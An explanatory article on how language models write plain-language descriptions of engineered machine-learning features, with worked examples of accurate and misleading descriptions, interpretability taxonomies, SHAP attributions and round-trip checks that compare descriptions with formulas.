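# Language-model descriptions of engineered features: how they are written, whether they are accurate, and whether they help people understand

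## Engineered features and the problem of reading them

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to predict something about a new one: whether a customer will leave, whether a machine part will fail, whether a student will run out of time in a test. The model works from a list of measurements of the case, and each measurement is a *feature*. Some features sit in the data ready-made, such as a customer's age. Others are *engineered features*, which a person or a program computes from raw records by taking an average, a rank, a trend or something far more elaborate. A shop may hold hundreds of transactions for one customer, and a model that predicts one thing about that customer needs those rows boiled down to a fixed set of numbers. (Neural networks also form features of their own during training, inside their neurons, and those come with no name or formula at all.)

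Many engineered features have names and formulas that few people can read. Developers now use language models to describe them in plain words. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that have learned from a very large body of text and write text on request. Their descriptions are inexpensive to produce and usually fluent. It is harder to establish whether the descriptions are accurate and whether they help anybody understand more or decide better. The answers depend first on what the features are like.

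### How software builds features

Making features by hand is slow because someone has to think of each one and write the code for it. In *AutoML Feature Engineering for Student Modeling Yields High Accuracy, but Limited Interpretability*, Bosch (2021) cites an estimate that building models of students cost close to $75,000 in one especially expensive case, much of it for the time and expertise that machine learning requires. This makes software that produces features in bulk appealing.

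Featuretools, an open-source Python library, does this for linked tables. Its method, deep feature synthesis, stacks simple operations called primitives, and the number of layers is the feature's depth. An aggregation primitive turns many rows into one value, such as the number of sessions a customer has had on a website. A transform primitive turns one value into another, such as a date into a month. *Deep Feature Synthesis*, a page of the library's documentation, gives an example with five customers, 35 sessions and 500 transactions. The feature `MEAN(sessions.SUM(transactions.amount))` has a depth of two because it adds up the amounts within each session, then averages those totals over the customer's sessions. Customer 1 spent 9,025.62 over eight sessions, so the value is 1,128.20.

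A single feature name can be read with some patience. The difficulty is partly that there are so many features and partly that some are nearly alike. On its default settings, Featuretools produces 75 features per customer from three small tables, including `STD(sessions.SKEW(transactions.amount))`, which measures how much the skew of a customer's transaction amounts varies from session to session. For customer 1, `MEAN(transactions.amount)` is 71.63 and `MEAN(sessions.MEAN(transactions.amount))` is 72.77, because the first weights every transaction equally and the second weights every session equally. A loose paraphrase such as "average amount spent" would fit both.

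TSFRESH, also a Python library, works on time series, meaning measurements in time order. Christ, Kempa-Liehr and Feindt (2016), in *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications*, define a feature of a time series as the result of a mapping

$$\theta_k : \mathbb{R}^{n} \to \mathbb{R},$$

which takes all *n* values of the series and returns a single number that captures one aspect of it. The maximum is such a mapping, and so is the number of peaks. The catalog in tsfresh's *Overview on extracted features* runs from the mean to entropy measures and coefficients of Fourier and wavelet transforms. Many of these calculators take parameters, and the library runs them at several settings, which is how 63 ways of characterizing a series grow into as many as 794 features by the count of Renault, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Feature Engineering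 for Time Series Classification*.

TSFRESH can then discard most of these features. It tests each one separately for a statistical link with the outcome, then corrects for multiple testing to keep the expected share of irrelevant features among those it keeps below a chosen level, which was 10% in the experiments of Christ and colleagues. They define a feature as relevant if and only if it and the outcome are not statistically independent, regardless of whether the feature makes sense to a person. The filter also tends to keep or drop closely related features, such as the mean and the median, together. To address this, Christ and colleagues propose combining correlated features into principal components, but these are weighted mixtures of many inputs and are even harder to name.

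People put up with this because the features predict well. Renault and colleagues paired 11 feature-building tools with nine standard classifiers on 112 collections of time series and found that the best combinations predicted about as accurately as the leading specialized methods.

The names follow from how the software operates. As tsfresh's *Feature Calculator Naming* explains, one of the library's functions has to recover the series, the calculator and every parameter from the name alone, so the name strings them all together. Here is one name from each tool, as they occurred in Bosch's study of students taking a math test, next to a feature that Bosch made by hand:

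| Maker | Name | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Featuretools | `AVG_TIME_BETWEEN(rows.EventTime WHERE AccessionNumber = VH098834)` | Average time per action on one particular test item |
| TSFRESH | `per_problem_sec__cwt_coefficients__widths_(2, 5, 10, 20)__coeff_2__w_10` | Coefficient 2 of a continuous wavelet transform, at width 10, of the seconds spent on each problem |
| Human expert | Count of items with >= 5th percentile time spent | Number of items that the student did not rush through |

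The wavelet feature is hard to understand even with the right-hand column. A wavelet transform compares a series with a short wave at various positions and widths, so a high value means, very roughly, that the student's time per problem rose and then fell around one place in the sequence. That still doesn't explain why such a pattern would matter.

### Accurate models with inputs that are hard to read

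Bosch's study measured both prediction and readability on the same features. The data came from a 2019 competition based on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program. Software had logged the actions of 2,464 eighth-grade students in the first part of a timed math test, and competitors had to predict who would use their time efficiently in the second part. Students counted as efficient if they finished every problem and were not among the fastest 5% on any of them; 60.4% met this definition. Competitors saw the labels for half the students and made predictions for the other half.

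Bosch extracted 460 features from the full 30 minutes of activity with TSFRESH and 2,980 with Featuretools. He added 990 by hand. He then used a selection procedure to cut the total to 530 and trained an ensemble of 500 randomized decision trees on them. The entry came third, with a Cohen's kappa of .212 and an AUC of .665. Kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random efficient student above a random inefficient one, where .5 is chance.

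The "high accuracy" of the title is therefore high by the standard of that competition. On the organizers' combined scale, from 0 for chance to 2 for perfection, Bosch scored 0.542 and the winner 0.566, so even the winner predicted these students poorly. The entry also mixed automatic and hand-made features, so its rank does not show how well the automatic ones worked alone. Bosch's tests of one feature at a time are better evidence. The average AUC was .530 for TSFRESH features, .512 for hand-made features and .502 for Featuretools features, the last barely above chance. Yet the two best single features, at .657 and .654, were hand-made, and Bosch had derived them directly from the definition of the label. Bosch also warns that a task about timing suits TSFRESH, which was built for time series.

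To judge interpretability, Bosch surveyed six researchers who had published on educational data mining and had extracted features from student logs. They saw the five most predictive features of each kind, in random order, and did not know that software had devised some of them. They read a definition of each feature in words and rated, from 1 to 5, how much effort it took to understand and how much they could infer from its value about a student's learning experience. Then they saw the feature's name and rated how much of the definition they could have guessed from it. They rated the hand-made features as taking much less effort to understand and offering much more insight. Definitions were hardest to guess from TSFRESH names. They were nearly as easy to guess from Featuretools names as from hand-made ones, though one respondent said the length of the Featuretools names made them hard to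 parse.

Six people are too few for statistical claims, as Bosch acknowledges. But the study still bears on whether plain language will solve the problem. Bosch had written plain-language definitions from the software's documentation and the research behind it, work the paper calls "laborious", and the experts who read them still found the automatic features harder to understand.

Some of the features were themselves hard to interpret. One of the five best Featuretools features was the skew of the distribution of the number of events in a single problem. Most students visited that problem only once, so they had one number rather than a distribution. Bosch eventually worked out that the feature picked up students who came back to the problem later, and whether their longer visit was the earlier or the later one. Another feature, `MODE(rows.WEEKDAY(EventTime) WHERE items.ItemType = TimeLeftMessage)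 = 0.0`, meant that the student took the test on a Monday. Anyone can understand that feature once it is in English, and many teachers would then object to a model that used it, which is perhaps the best argument for rewording features.

### What makes a feature interpretable, and for whom

"Interpretable" covers several things in Bosch's survey, and Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) try to list them in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. Their taxonomy grew out of projects with users in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring. In the child welfare project, social workers deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate received a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a simple linear model with over 400 features. Although people had chosen every feature by hand and worded it in English, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features,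 such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts its format | Color fails until someone converts it to numbers |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Normalized horsepower |
| Readable | It uses words and codes the reader knows | `x12` fails |
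| Human-worded | It has the phrasing most natural to the reader | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity the reader can reason about | Age passes; the logarithm of humidity may not |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Parents' missing birth dates, for risk to a child, fail |
| Abstract concept | Experts combine several measurements into a familiar idea | "Participation" in an online course |
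| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the heart-rate trace |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | "Test grade over time" fails: it might be a slope or a difference |

Which of these matter depends on the reader. Developers and theorists study the model, so they want features in the form the model receives. Decision makers, such as the social workers, and the people affected by their decisions usually know little about machine learning and want features that correspond to things in the real world. Ethicists who audit a model may need either, depending on their training. These needs can conflict. For example, normalized horsepower suits the model better than plain horsepower but is less useful to a driver.

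Zytek and colleagues drew the taxonomy from experience and do not present it as complete or tested. It is useful here because it shows what better wording can and cannot do. A careful definition can make a feature readable, and an exact one can make it simulatable, but no wording can make it meaningful. One child welfare expert read a clear statement that the model rated a child's risk lower when two parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not imagine why that would be protective.

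Rewording can also mislead. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a model that raises its prediction of reoffending when a person is Black. If a developer grouped race under a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation would be easier to read but would hide the most important fact, that the model uses race.

Papers on interpretable features rarely test whether people can understand them. Of 106 papers that mentioned such features, Zytek and colleagues found 30 with any sort of definition and only one that directly quantified interpretability with a user study. In that study, Yadav and colleagues gave 35 people a feature's definition and formula and asked them to calculate its value on new data. A later paper, *Interpretable Feature Engineering for Structured Data* (Bouadi, 2024), defines interpretability as the ability of domain experts to understand a feature and relate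 it to concepts in their field, but it uses a program rather than experts to judge this. The program searches a database of domain knowledge and returns 1 or 0. If it lacks information about a feature and does not recognize the unit of measurement, it rejects the feature. This may be a sensible filter, but it doesn't show that experts understand the features it accepts.

### Attributions, and what they attach to

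A reader can know what every feature means and still not know which ones drove a particular prediction. To find out, developers commonly use an *attribution*, a number that measures how much a feature moved a given prediction. SHAP values are the usual kind. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces the idea to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought it into machine learning in 2010, and it spread widely after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper and the software that followed.

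Imagine learning the values of a case's features one at a time and watching the model's expected prediction change at each step. The size of a feature's step depends on which features came before it, so SHAP averages the step over every possible order. By the definition in *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, the attribution of feature *j* for a case *x* comes to

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v_x(B_\pi \cup \{j\}) - v_x(B_\pi)\bigr].$$

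*p* is the number of features, and *p*! (1 × 2 × … × *p*) is the number of orders they can come in. The sum runs over every order π. *B*_π is the set of features that come before *j* in that order, and *v*ₓ(*B*_π) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when *j* is added, and dividing by *p*! averages this change over all the orders.

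Suppose a model with two features, A and B, estimates the probability that a student will manage the time well. Before either value is available, the estimate is 0.60, the base value. In one order, A lifts it to 0.77 and B then brings it down to 0.70. In the other, B lowers it to 0.57 and A then lifts it to 0.70. A's steps are +0.17 and +0.13, which average +0.15. B's are −0.07 and −0.03, which average −0.05. The attributions and the base value add up to the prediction:

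$$0.60 + 0.15 - 0.05 = 0.70.$$

They always do, which is much of the method's appeal. The numbers apply only to the model's output, so +0.15 does not mean that changing A would change how the student behaves.

Now suppose A is the wavelet coefficient from the table of names. The explanation becomes `per_problem_sec__cwt_coefficients__widths_(2, 5, 10, 20)__coeff_2__w_10: +0.15`. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader can't tell what raised the estimate by 15 percentage points. An attribution is only as readable as the feature it belongs to. Zytek and colleagues met a mild form of this problem with six clinicians who used SHAP values to study predicted complications after heart surgery. The features, such as a patient's mean pulse, were not obscure, but the clinicians often found the recorded pulse signal more useful than its average.

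### Four questions about a description

Suppose a language model has to describe the best of Bosch's TSFRESH features, "per-problem seconds, absolute energy". The formula squares the seconds spent on each problem and adds up the squares. A student who spends 10 seconds on one problem and 50 on another scores 2,600, while a student who spends 30 on each scores 1,800, although both spend 60 seconds in total. A fair description is that the feature grows with time spent and gives extra weight to long stretches on a single problem. A language model that relied on the word "energy" might write that the feature shows how energetically the student worked.

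*Faithfulness* is agreement between the text and what the feature or model does. Checking it requires the formula and some data but no reader. The "energetically" version fails this check.

*Perceived understanding* is how well readers say they understand. The false version could easily score highest on this measure, since it is short and sounds like it describes something about a student. Bosch's survey measured perceived understanding, because its six experts rated effort and insight without being asked to work anything out.

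*Comprehension* is how well readers do on questions with right answers, such as which of the two students above has the higher value. Yadav and colleagues' calculation task tests this. Tang and Bosch later ran experiments in which students read engineered features in plain English.

The *quality of decisions* is another separate matter. A teacher might understand the feature perfectly and still choose the wrong students to help by following the model when its prediction is wrong. This is called over-reliance, and a clear, confidently worded explanation could make it worse. To detect it, researchers need an experiment in which people make decisions with and without the explanation, and they need to know which decisions were right.

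## How a language model writes a description from a feature's definition

A feature's formula contains everything a reader needs to know about how software computes it, so one way to get a description is to translate the formula into English piece by piece. Featuretools includes a function for this, `describe_feature`, which needs no language model. It has a sentence template for each operation, with a gap for whatever the operation acts on. If the template for `SUM` is "the sum of …" and the one for `MEAN` is "the average of …", then `MEAN(sessions.SUM(transactions.amount))` comes out roughly like this:

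> The average of the sum of the amount of all transactions for each session, over all sessions for each customer.

This is accurate, costs nothing and never varies. It also distinguishes the average transaction amount from the average of the session averages. But the reader has to work out which "of" belongs to which operation, and can follow about two layers at most. The description of `STD(sessions.SKEW(transactions.amount))` would begin "the standard deviation of the skewness of the amount of all transactions", which is hardly easier to read than the formula.

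Developers can improve the result by giving the function their own templates, or their own wording for a particular feature. If a developer describes the inner feature as "the customer's total spending in a session", the full description becomes "the average of the customer's total spending in a session", which is easy to follow. But somebody still has to write that phrase, and doing this for hundreds of features is the laborious work that Bosch did by hand. Templates also don't explain what a feature's values mean. For example, high skew in a customer's transaction amounts usually means many small purchases and a few very large ones, but that isn't in the formula.

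### What goes into the prompt

A language model can do the rewording and add the meaning. The developer sends it a *prompt*, the text the model responds to, containing the feature's definition and some background, and the model returns a sentence or a paragraph. The *explainer* module in featcopilot, a Python library for feature engineering, does this in very little code. For each feature, it sends the name, the code (or the recorded transformation, if there is no code) and, optionally, descriptions of the source columns and the prediction task. The library stores the text returned by the model (GPT-5.2 by default) with the feature and can print it in a report next to the feature's mean, standard deviation and code.

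The module does not compare the text with the code. If the call to the language model fails, the report shows "Feature based on:" and a list of columns, and the developer sees an error message only after switching on detailed logging. The library's own documentation does not always match its code. It describes a setting called `batch_size` as the number of features to explain in each call, but the code sends one feature at a time and never uses the setting.

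The feature's definition is the only input a prompt must include. Given only a name such as "absolute energy", the model may guess what the feature computes. Even a formula may omit details that the code usually includes, because an operation's name does not always specify what the operation does.

Column descriptions matter because data often use codes that can't be guessed from the column's name. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) uses a survey of married women in Indonesia in which 0 means that the wife works and 1 means that she does not. The survey also codes good media exposure as 0 and poor exposure as 1. A language model given only the column name "wife working" would very likely write that 1 means the wife works.

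If the prompt also includes the prediction task, the language model can suggest why the feature might matter. For example, if the goal is to predict which customers will leave, it might write that customers whose spending varies a lot are less loyal. This is a guess that the formula cannot confirm. Readers need to distinguish it from the description of what the feature computes, so it helps to put the two on separate lines.

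featcopilot's explanations are meant for "non-technical stakeholders", but the function has no setting for who they are, so a social worker and a bank clerk would get the same kind of text. Zytek and colleagues' projects suggest that this makes the explanations less useful, because their users differed a good deal in what they wanted from a feature.

Sample values show the scale and coding of a column and let the model check its interpretation against actual numbers. featcopilot sends no sample values, even though it calculates a mean and standard deviation for its report. To protect privacy, *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) suggests replacing real rows with anonymized or synthetic ones, running the language model locally, or omitting the examples.

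### A description that reads well and is wrong

Consider the feature `MIN(assessments.PERCENTILE(score))`, computed for each student from a table of test results. `PERCENTILE` replaces every score with its rank as a fraction of all the scores in the column, and `MIN` then takes each student's lowest rank. Three students have taken the same two tests:

| Student | Scores on tests 1 and 2 | Ranks among all six scores | Value of the feature | Value if ranks were within each test |
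|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 70 | 0.17 and 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| B | 55 and 90 | 0.33 and 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 60 and 80 | 0.50 and 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The formula ranks results from both tests together because it has no step that groups them by test. A language model could easily misdescribe the feature as "the student's weakest result compared with peers on the same test", which is short, fluent and the sort of thing a teacher would want to know.

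B and C each came second out of three on the test where they ranked lower, but a teacher who believed the description would take their values, 0.33 and 0.50, to mean that B had fallen further behind the class than C. C's value comes from test 1, even though C came first on it, because that test was harder and everyone scored lower on it. The feature therefore mixes how well a student did with how hard the tests were. A student who sat only hard tests would get a low value without doing badly compared with other students.

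A correct description need not be longer. A higher score always has a higher rank in the pooled list, so a student's lowest rank belongs to their lowest score. The feature is therefore where the student's lowest score falls among all scores on all tests. C's lowest score is 60, and half of all the scores are 60 or below, which gives 0.50. A template's output would not include this simplification. It would be something like "the minimum of the percentile rank of the score of all assessments for each student", which isn't false but leaves unclear what the rank is relative to.

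Some inputs would make the mistake less likely. Code that ranks the whole column shows that marks are ranked across all tests, not within each one. Sample values can show this too, if the model does the arithmetic. With three students per test, the lowest possible rank within a test is one third, so a value of 0.17 rules out the same-test reading. A column description such as "the student's mark on the test" could make the mistake more likely, because it is accurate but suggests the same-test reading.

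### Features that arrive with their own explanation

The methods described so far start with an existing feature and then describe it. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which a language model invents a feature and explains it in one step. This seems to avoid the problem, because a model that starts from the meaning of the data should produce meaningful features.

CAAFE, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for later systems. The user writes a description of the dataset. The software adds the column names, their types, the percentage of missing values and ten random rows, and sends all this to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. The model replies with a name and description for a new feature, a line headed "Usefulness", some sample inputs and then Python code. The software runs the code, trains a classifier with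 the new feature, and keeps the feature if accuracy and AUC improve on average over ten random splits of the data. It runs this whole process ten times. The description comes before the code because writing out intermediate steps tends to improve a model's answers. It is therefore a plan for code the model has not yet written, and the code can depart from it.

With GPT-4, CAAFE improved AUC on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average over all 14 from 0.798 to 0.822. By the paper's per-dataset figures, about three-quarters of the total gain came from one dataset of tic-tac-toe boards, where AUC went from 0.70 to 0.95. The next largest gain was on a balance-scale dataset whose description contained the rule for working out which way the scale tips.

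When Hollmann and colleagues also hid the column names and dataset description from the model, GPT-4's average fell to 0.800, barely better than adding no features. GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without this information. Abhyankar and colleagues found that their system, LLM-FE, lost much of its performance without it, but only a little without sample rows. These tests measured prediction, so they are indirect evidence about descriptions, but they suggest that information about what the columns mean helps a capable model far more than a few sample values do.

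LLM-FE develops several groups of candidate programs separately. In each round, it picks successful programs from one group and gives them to the language model as examples for writing new ones. It scores each new program by how well a prediction model performs with the program's features. The instructions call for a clear explanation of how each feature works and why it matters, but the prompt ends by limiting the model to a one-sentence summary above the code.

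Zou, Utke and colleagues (2026), in *PromptFE*, have the model write a compact formula instead of code, then a description, then an explanation of its usefulness. Their prompt includes the meaning and range of each column and a definition of each operation. In their example, on credit card clients in Taiwan, the model proposed

$$\text{September bill} \times \log\lvert\text{September bill} - \text{August bill}\rvert .$$

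The accompanying text describes the second part as the log of the difference between the bills. However, the prompt defines `log` as the logarithm of the *absolute value*, so the sign of the difference does not affect the feature. If the September bill is 50,000 Taiwan dollars, the feature is about 460,500 (using natural logarithms) whether the August bill was 40,000 or 60,000. Someone reading only the description could not tell how the feature handles a negative difference.

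In the "usefulness" part, the model wrote that the feature can "effectively highlight significant changes in spending patterns", which is even less accurate. A client whose bill changed by only 1,000 to reach 100,000 gets a value of about 690,800, about 50% more than the client whose 50,000 bill changed by 10,000. The feature multiplies the logarithm of the change by the full bill, and the logarithm shrinks the differences between changes, so the feature mostly reflects how large the bill is.

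### Whether anyone tested the explanations

Hollmann and colleagues present the comments as a way to make automated machine learning interpretable, but their experiments tested only whether the features improved prediction. They acknowledge that a language model may invent things and that its explanations can seem logical without being grounded in reality. When the code for a feature raised an error, as it did for 52 features (7.4% of those generated), the software passed the error message back to the model to fix, but a faulty comment raises no error.

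One of the paper's own examples seems to contain a wrong comment. In a run on the tic-tac-toe data, where the task is to predict whether x has won, the model added a feature with the comment "Number of ways o can win on the board". The software kept the feature because AUC on the validation data rose from 0.987 to 1.000. The code counts lines of three squares that hold the value 2. In the paper's prompt, 2 seems to stand for x, because one sample board has three 2s across the middle and is labeled as a win for x. If so, the feature works very well, but its comment names the wrong player. The classifier never sees the comment, so a rise in AUC is not evidence that the comment is right.

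A comment can also describe the code accurately but give a bad reason for the feature. For data on children with sore throats, the model combined fever with a runny nose and explained that both are among the most common symptoms of respiratory infections, including strep throat. But doctors generally consider a runny nose a sign of a viral infection rather than strep, which is bacterial. The feature may still help, because a classifier can use the combination as evidence against strep, though a doctor would be right to object to the explanation.

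The comments do have one clear use, which is to expose the assumptions behind the model's choice of a feature. Hollmann and colleagues made up a small, deliberately biased dataset for telling doctors from nurses by first name. GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a" and wrote in its comment that such names might be more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias. The code alone shows only a check on the last letter. This is a single constructed case, but it is a better reason to value the comments than their fluency.

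Most later work also relies on prediction scores, which the main experiments on PromptFE and LLM-FE compare. Zou and colleagues' software rejects invalid or repeated formulas, but these checks don't cover the explanations. As evidence of interpretability, Abhyankar and colleagues give an example in which the model produced clinically meaningful features when given the column names, and an arbitrary square root of a product without them. The example is persuasive about the value of column names, but it isn't a test with readers.

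*Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes 15 candidate features per round, and a statistical model estimates how useful each will be and how uncertain that estimate is. When two candidates are hard to separate and the possible gain is large enough, the system shows both to a person, who says which looks better. The researchers recruited 31 machine-learning engineers, researchers and graduate students to build features for predicting airline passengers' satisfaction, and assigned each to one of three ways of working with the model. Participants using the full system produced significantly better features than those who directed the model themselves.

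People can hardly choose sensibly between two features they don't understand, so asking them to choose comes close to testing readability. But the study measured the quality of the final features, the time taken, mental workload, satisfaction and trust, none of which shows what the participants understood. They were also specialists who had seen SHAP values for the original features before they began, so their results are weak evidence about the customers, patients or social workers who might read a description.

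### The preference for simple operations

The system that invents a feature also determines how hard it will be to explain. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) had four language models build features on 27 datasets by choosing from a list of 21 operations. They classed ten operations as simple, such as adding or dividing two columns, and the rest as complex, such as `GroupByThenMean`, which could give the average income in a customer's region. They collected 27,000 features from each model and compared its choices of operation with those of OpenFE, a conventional program that generates a large number of candidate features and keeps the ones that predict best.

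| Source of features | Most frequent operation | Its share | Datasets improved | Average change in AUC, relative to no new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | Rank within a group | 13.4% | 21 of 27 | +0.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Multiply | 32.3% | 10 of 27 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Divide | 26.9% | 6 of 27 | −1.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average within a group | 19.0% | 16 of 27 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | Average within a group | 21.1% | 14 of 27 | +0.16% |

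GPT-4o-mini had the strongest preference for simple operations. Five operations made up 94% of its choices, four of them basic arithmetic, and it almost never took an average within a group. The two small open models chose complex operations more often than the two commercial ones and got better results by doing so. When Küken and colleagues replaced the names of the operations with numbers, the choices became much more even and the preference for simple operations disappeared. The preference therefore seems to come from the meaning of the names and not from the layout of the prompt.

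The study is limited because it uses OpenFE's choices as a stand-in for the best possible ones and tests only models from 2024. Küken and colleagues tried the larger GPT-4o on four datasets, and it still favored simple operations, but much stronger models have appeared since. The choice of operations also depends on how a system uses the model. In LLM-FE, Abhyankar and colleagues sometimes instruct the model to avoid basic arithmetic and give it a list of more advanced operations to use instead. By Küken and colleagues' definition, about 45% of LLM-FE's features are complex, whereas multiplication and division make up as much as 75% of the operations in CAAFE's.

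A preference for simple operations partly helps readers, because one short sentence can describe a feature such as the ratio of debt to income. But Küken and colleagues sorted the operations mainly by how much computation they need, not by how hard they are to understand. They count a logarithm as simple and the average income in a region as complex, though far more people could explain the second. Multiplying a client's age by the number of their bank accounts takes a single operation but gives a quantity that has no name, so in Zytek and colleagues' terms the feature is readable but hardly meaningful.

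The preference also limits how far one can generalize from these systems. Ratios and products are easy to explain, so a language model's success in explaining its own is weak evidence that it could explain the wavelet coefficients and nested aggregations that TSFRESH and Featuretools produce. If developers push models toward complex operations to gain accuracy, the features will be harder to explain. A description of a rank or an average within a group has to identify the right group, and the fluent description of the `PERCENTILE` feature got the group wrong.

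## Checking descriptions against definitions and data

Many explanations of machine-learning models are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. For example, a neural network contains no written definition of what each neuron responds to, so researchers have to infer it. Descriptions of engineered features are easier to check because a feature's definition is code that anyone can run, and a description is wrong if it contradicts that code.

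A person who understands a feature's formula can check the description by comparing it with the formula. That works for ten features but hardly for several hundred, and the people who most need the descriptions can't do it. Software can do part of this check by turning the description back into code.

### The round trip

In a round-trip check, a language model writes a description from the formula. Another model, or the same one in a fresh session, receives the description and the raw columns but not the formula, and writes a program from them. Software then runs the formula and the new program on the same *n* cases and counts how often they agree:

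$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\bigr].$$

Here *f* is the original feature, *f̂* is the program written from the description, and the bracket equals 1 if their values match and 0 if they don't.

The earlier example, `MIN(assessments.PERCENTILE(score))`, could be given the fluent but wrong description "the student's weakest result compared with peers on the same test". A program that follows it returns a different value from the formula for all three students, so agreement is zero. The correct description, "where the student's lowest score falls among all scores on all tests", gives full agreement. But the result depends on the cases used. If the table held only one test, the two rankings would be identical and the wrong description would pass.

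Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed the method as a test of models that write code. Because a model can sometimes guess the code without the description, they repeat the last step with an empty instruction, such as "TODO: Implement", and subtract that score from the original. The difference, which they call lift, is what the description contributed. On a set of short programming problems, the best of seven models recovered 40.2% of the functions with a lift of 30.4 points, so it would have recovered about 10% with no description. The weakest recovered 8.3%, and its lift was slightly below zero. The risk of guessing is greater with engineered features because a Featuretools name is practically the formula, so a fair check has to hide the name.

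A description can also pass by restating the code, which is why Allamanis and colleagues capped descriptions at 128 characters. Smith and Zilles (2023) found the same weakness in *Code Generation Based Grading*, which used the method to mark programming students' explanations of code. The method agreed moderately with human graders and differed mainly in being too lenient on line-by-line descriptions, which repeat what the code does without explaining its purpose.

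*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses the agreement score above to measure how correct code summaries are. It runs both programs on automatically generated inputs, which helps when two readings give the same results on the existing data. It also measures conciseness by testing how far the summary can be shortened before the resulting program behaves differently. Across all its measures, the scores agreed with ground-truth annotations 90% of the time.

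### A large test on spreadsheet formulas

None of these studies used features from Featuretools or TSFRESH. Spreadsheets provide the nearest test, because a formula that computes one column from others effectively creates an engineered feature. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a small benchmark that turns code for table columns into plain language and back, then compares the outputs.

Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, worked on a larger scale. They collected 7,833 formulas from public Excel workbooks and had GPT-4 describe each one. They wanted to use the descriptions to train models that write formulas, so they tried three automatic ways of weeding out bad ones:

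| Check | What GPT-4 does | Descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Writes Python from the description, which software runs and compares with the formula's output | 4,095 (52%) |
| Output prediction | Works out the column's values directly from the description | 2,266 (29%) |
| Direct judgment | Compares the description with the formula and decides whether they match | 5,246 (67%) |

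Some of the 48% of formulas that failed may still have correct descriptions, because the checker makes mistakes and some Excel functions have no easy equivalent in Python. The formulas that passed the round trip were simpler on average than the full set. The 1,403 descriptions (18%) that failed all three checks are the most likely to be wrong, but nobody labeled them by hand.

One experiment gives indirect evidence that the round trip sorts good descriptions from bad. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 2,266 of the accepted descriptions, and it solved 37% of 139 formula-writing tasks within five attempts, compared with 32% when it was fine-tuned on the 3,738 rejected ones. The difference is about seven tasks, and some of it may be due to the simpler formulas in the accepted set.

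### What a pass or a failure means

A check can fail because the description is wrong or because the model that wrote the code made a mistake. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) applied the check to GPT-4's descriptions of functions to keep only the correct ones. For that purpose, rejecting a few good descriptions does little harm. But a developer who wants to count the wrong descriptions needs a person to review the failures.

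Other checks can outperform the round trip. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on hand-labeled statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in which the round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and the rival method 0.85. F1 combines the share of a method's detections that are right with the share of real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect. Features should be easier to check because a program can compare two columns of numbers exactly, whereas a theorem has no output to compare.

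An ambiguous description can pass this check by luck. If the description is only "how the student's lowest score ranks", the model writing the code may happen to rank across all tests, as the feature does, while a teacher would assume a ranking within each test. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns of a related problem in translating ordinary language into logic, where two translations can agree and still misrepresent the original. One remedy is to have several models write programs from the same description. If the programs return different values, the wording is ambiguous.

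The instructions for writing a description also affect how accurately a function can be rebuilt from it. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) asks a model to describe a function's general goal rather than its details, then has a model rebuild the function from that description. The rebuilt programs often differ enough from the originals to serve as deliberately faulty versions for testing software. Developers who want descriptions for non-technical readers tend to give much the same instruction.

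Summaries can also be checked without rebuilding the code, by changing the code and seeing whether the summary changes too. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, making small changes to programs. When they altered a function called `get_min` to return the last item in a list instead of the smallest, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of human-written programs, a human evaluator could identify the change from 49.3% of GPT-4's summaries and 85.3% of GPT-5.2's. Some of the remaining summaries were accurate but too general to show the change.

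A developer can easily run the same test on a feature by changing one parameter in the formula, asking for a new description and seeing whether the text changes. If it doesn't, the reader can't tell from the description what that parameter does.

### Published translations against their formulas

In *Can Students Understand AI Decisions Based on Variables Extracted via AutoML?* (Tang and Bosch, 2024), students rated engineered features from two educational datasets. The slides for that paper show several features next to plain-English translations, as does a related paper on trust. Checking a translation against the feature's formula works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the translation.

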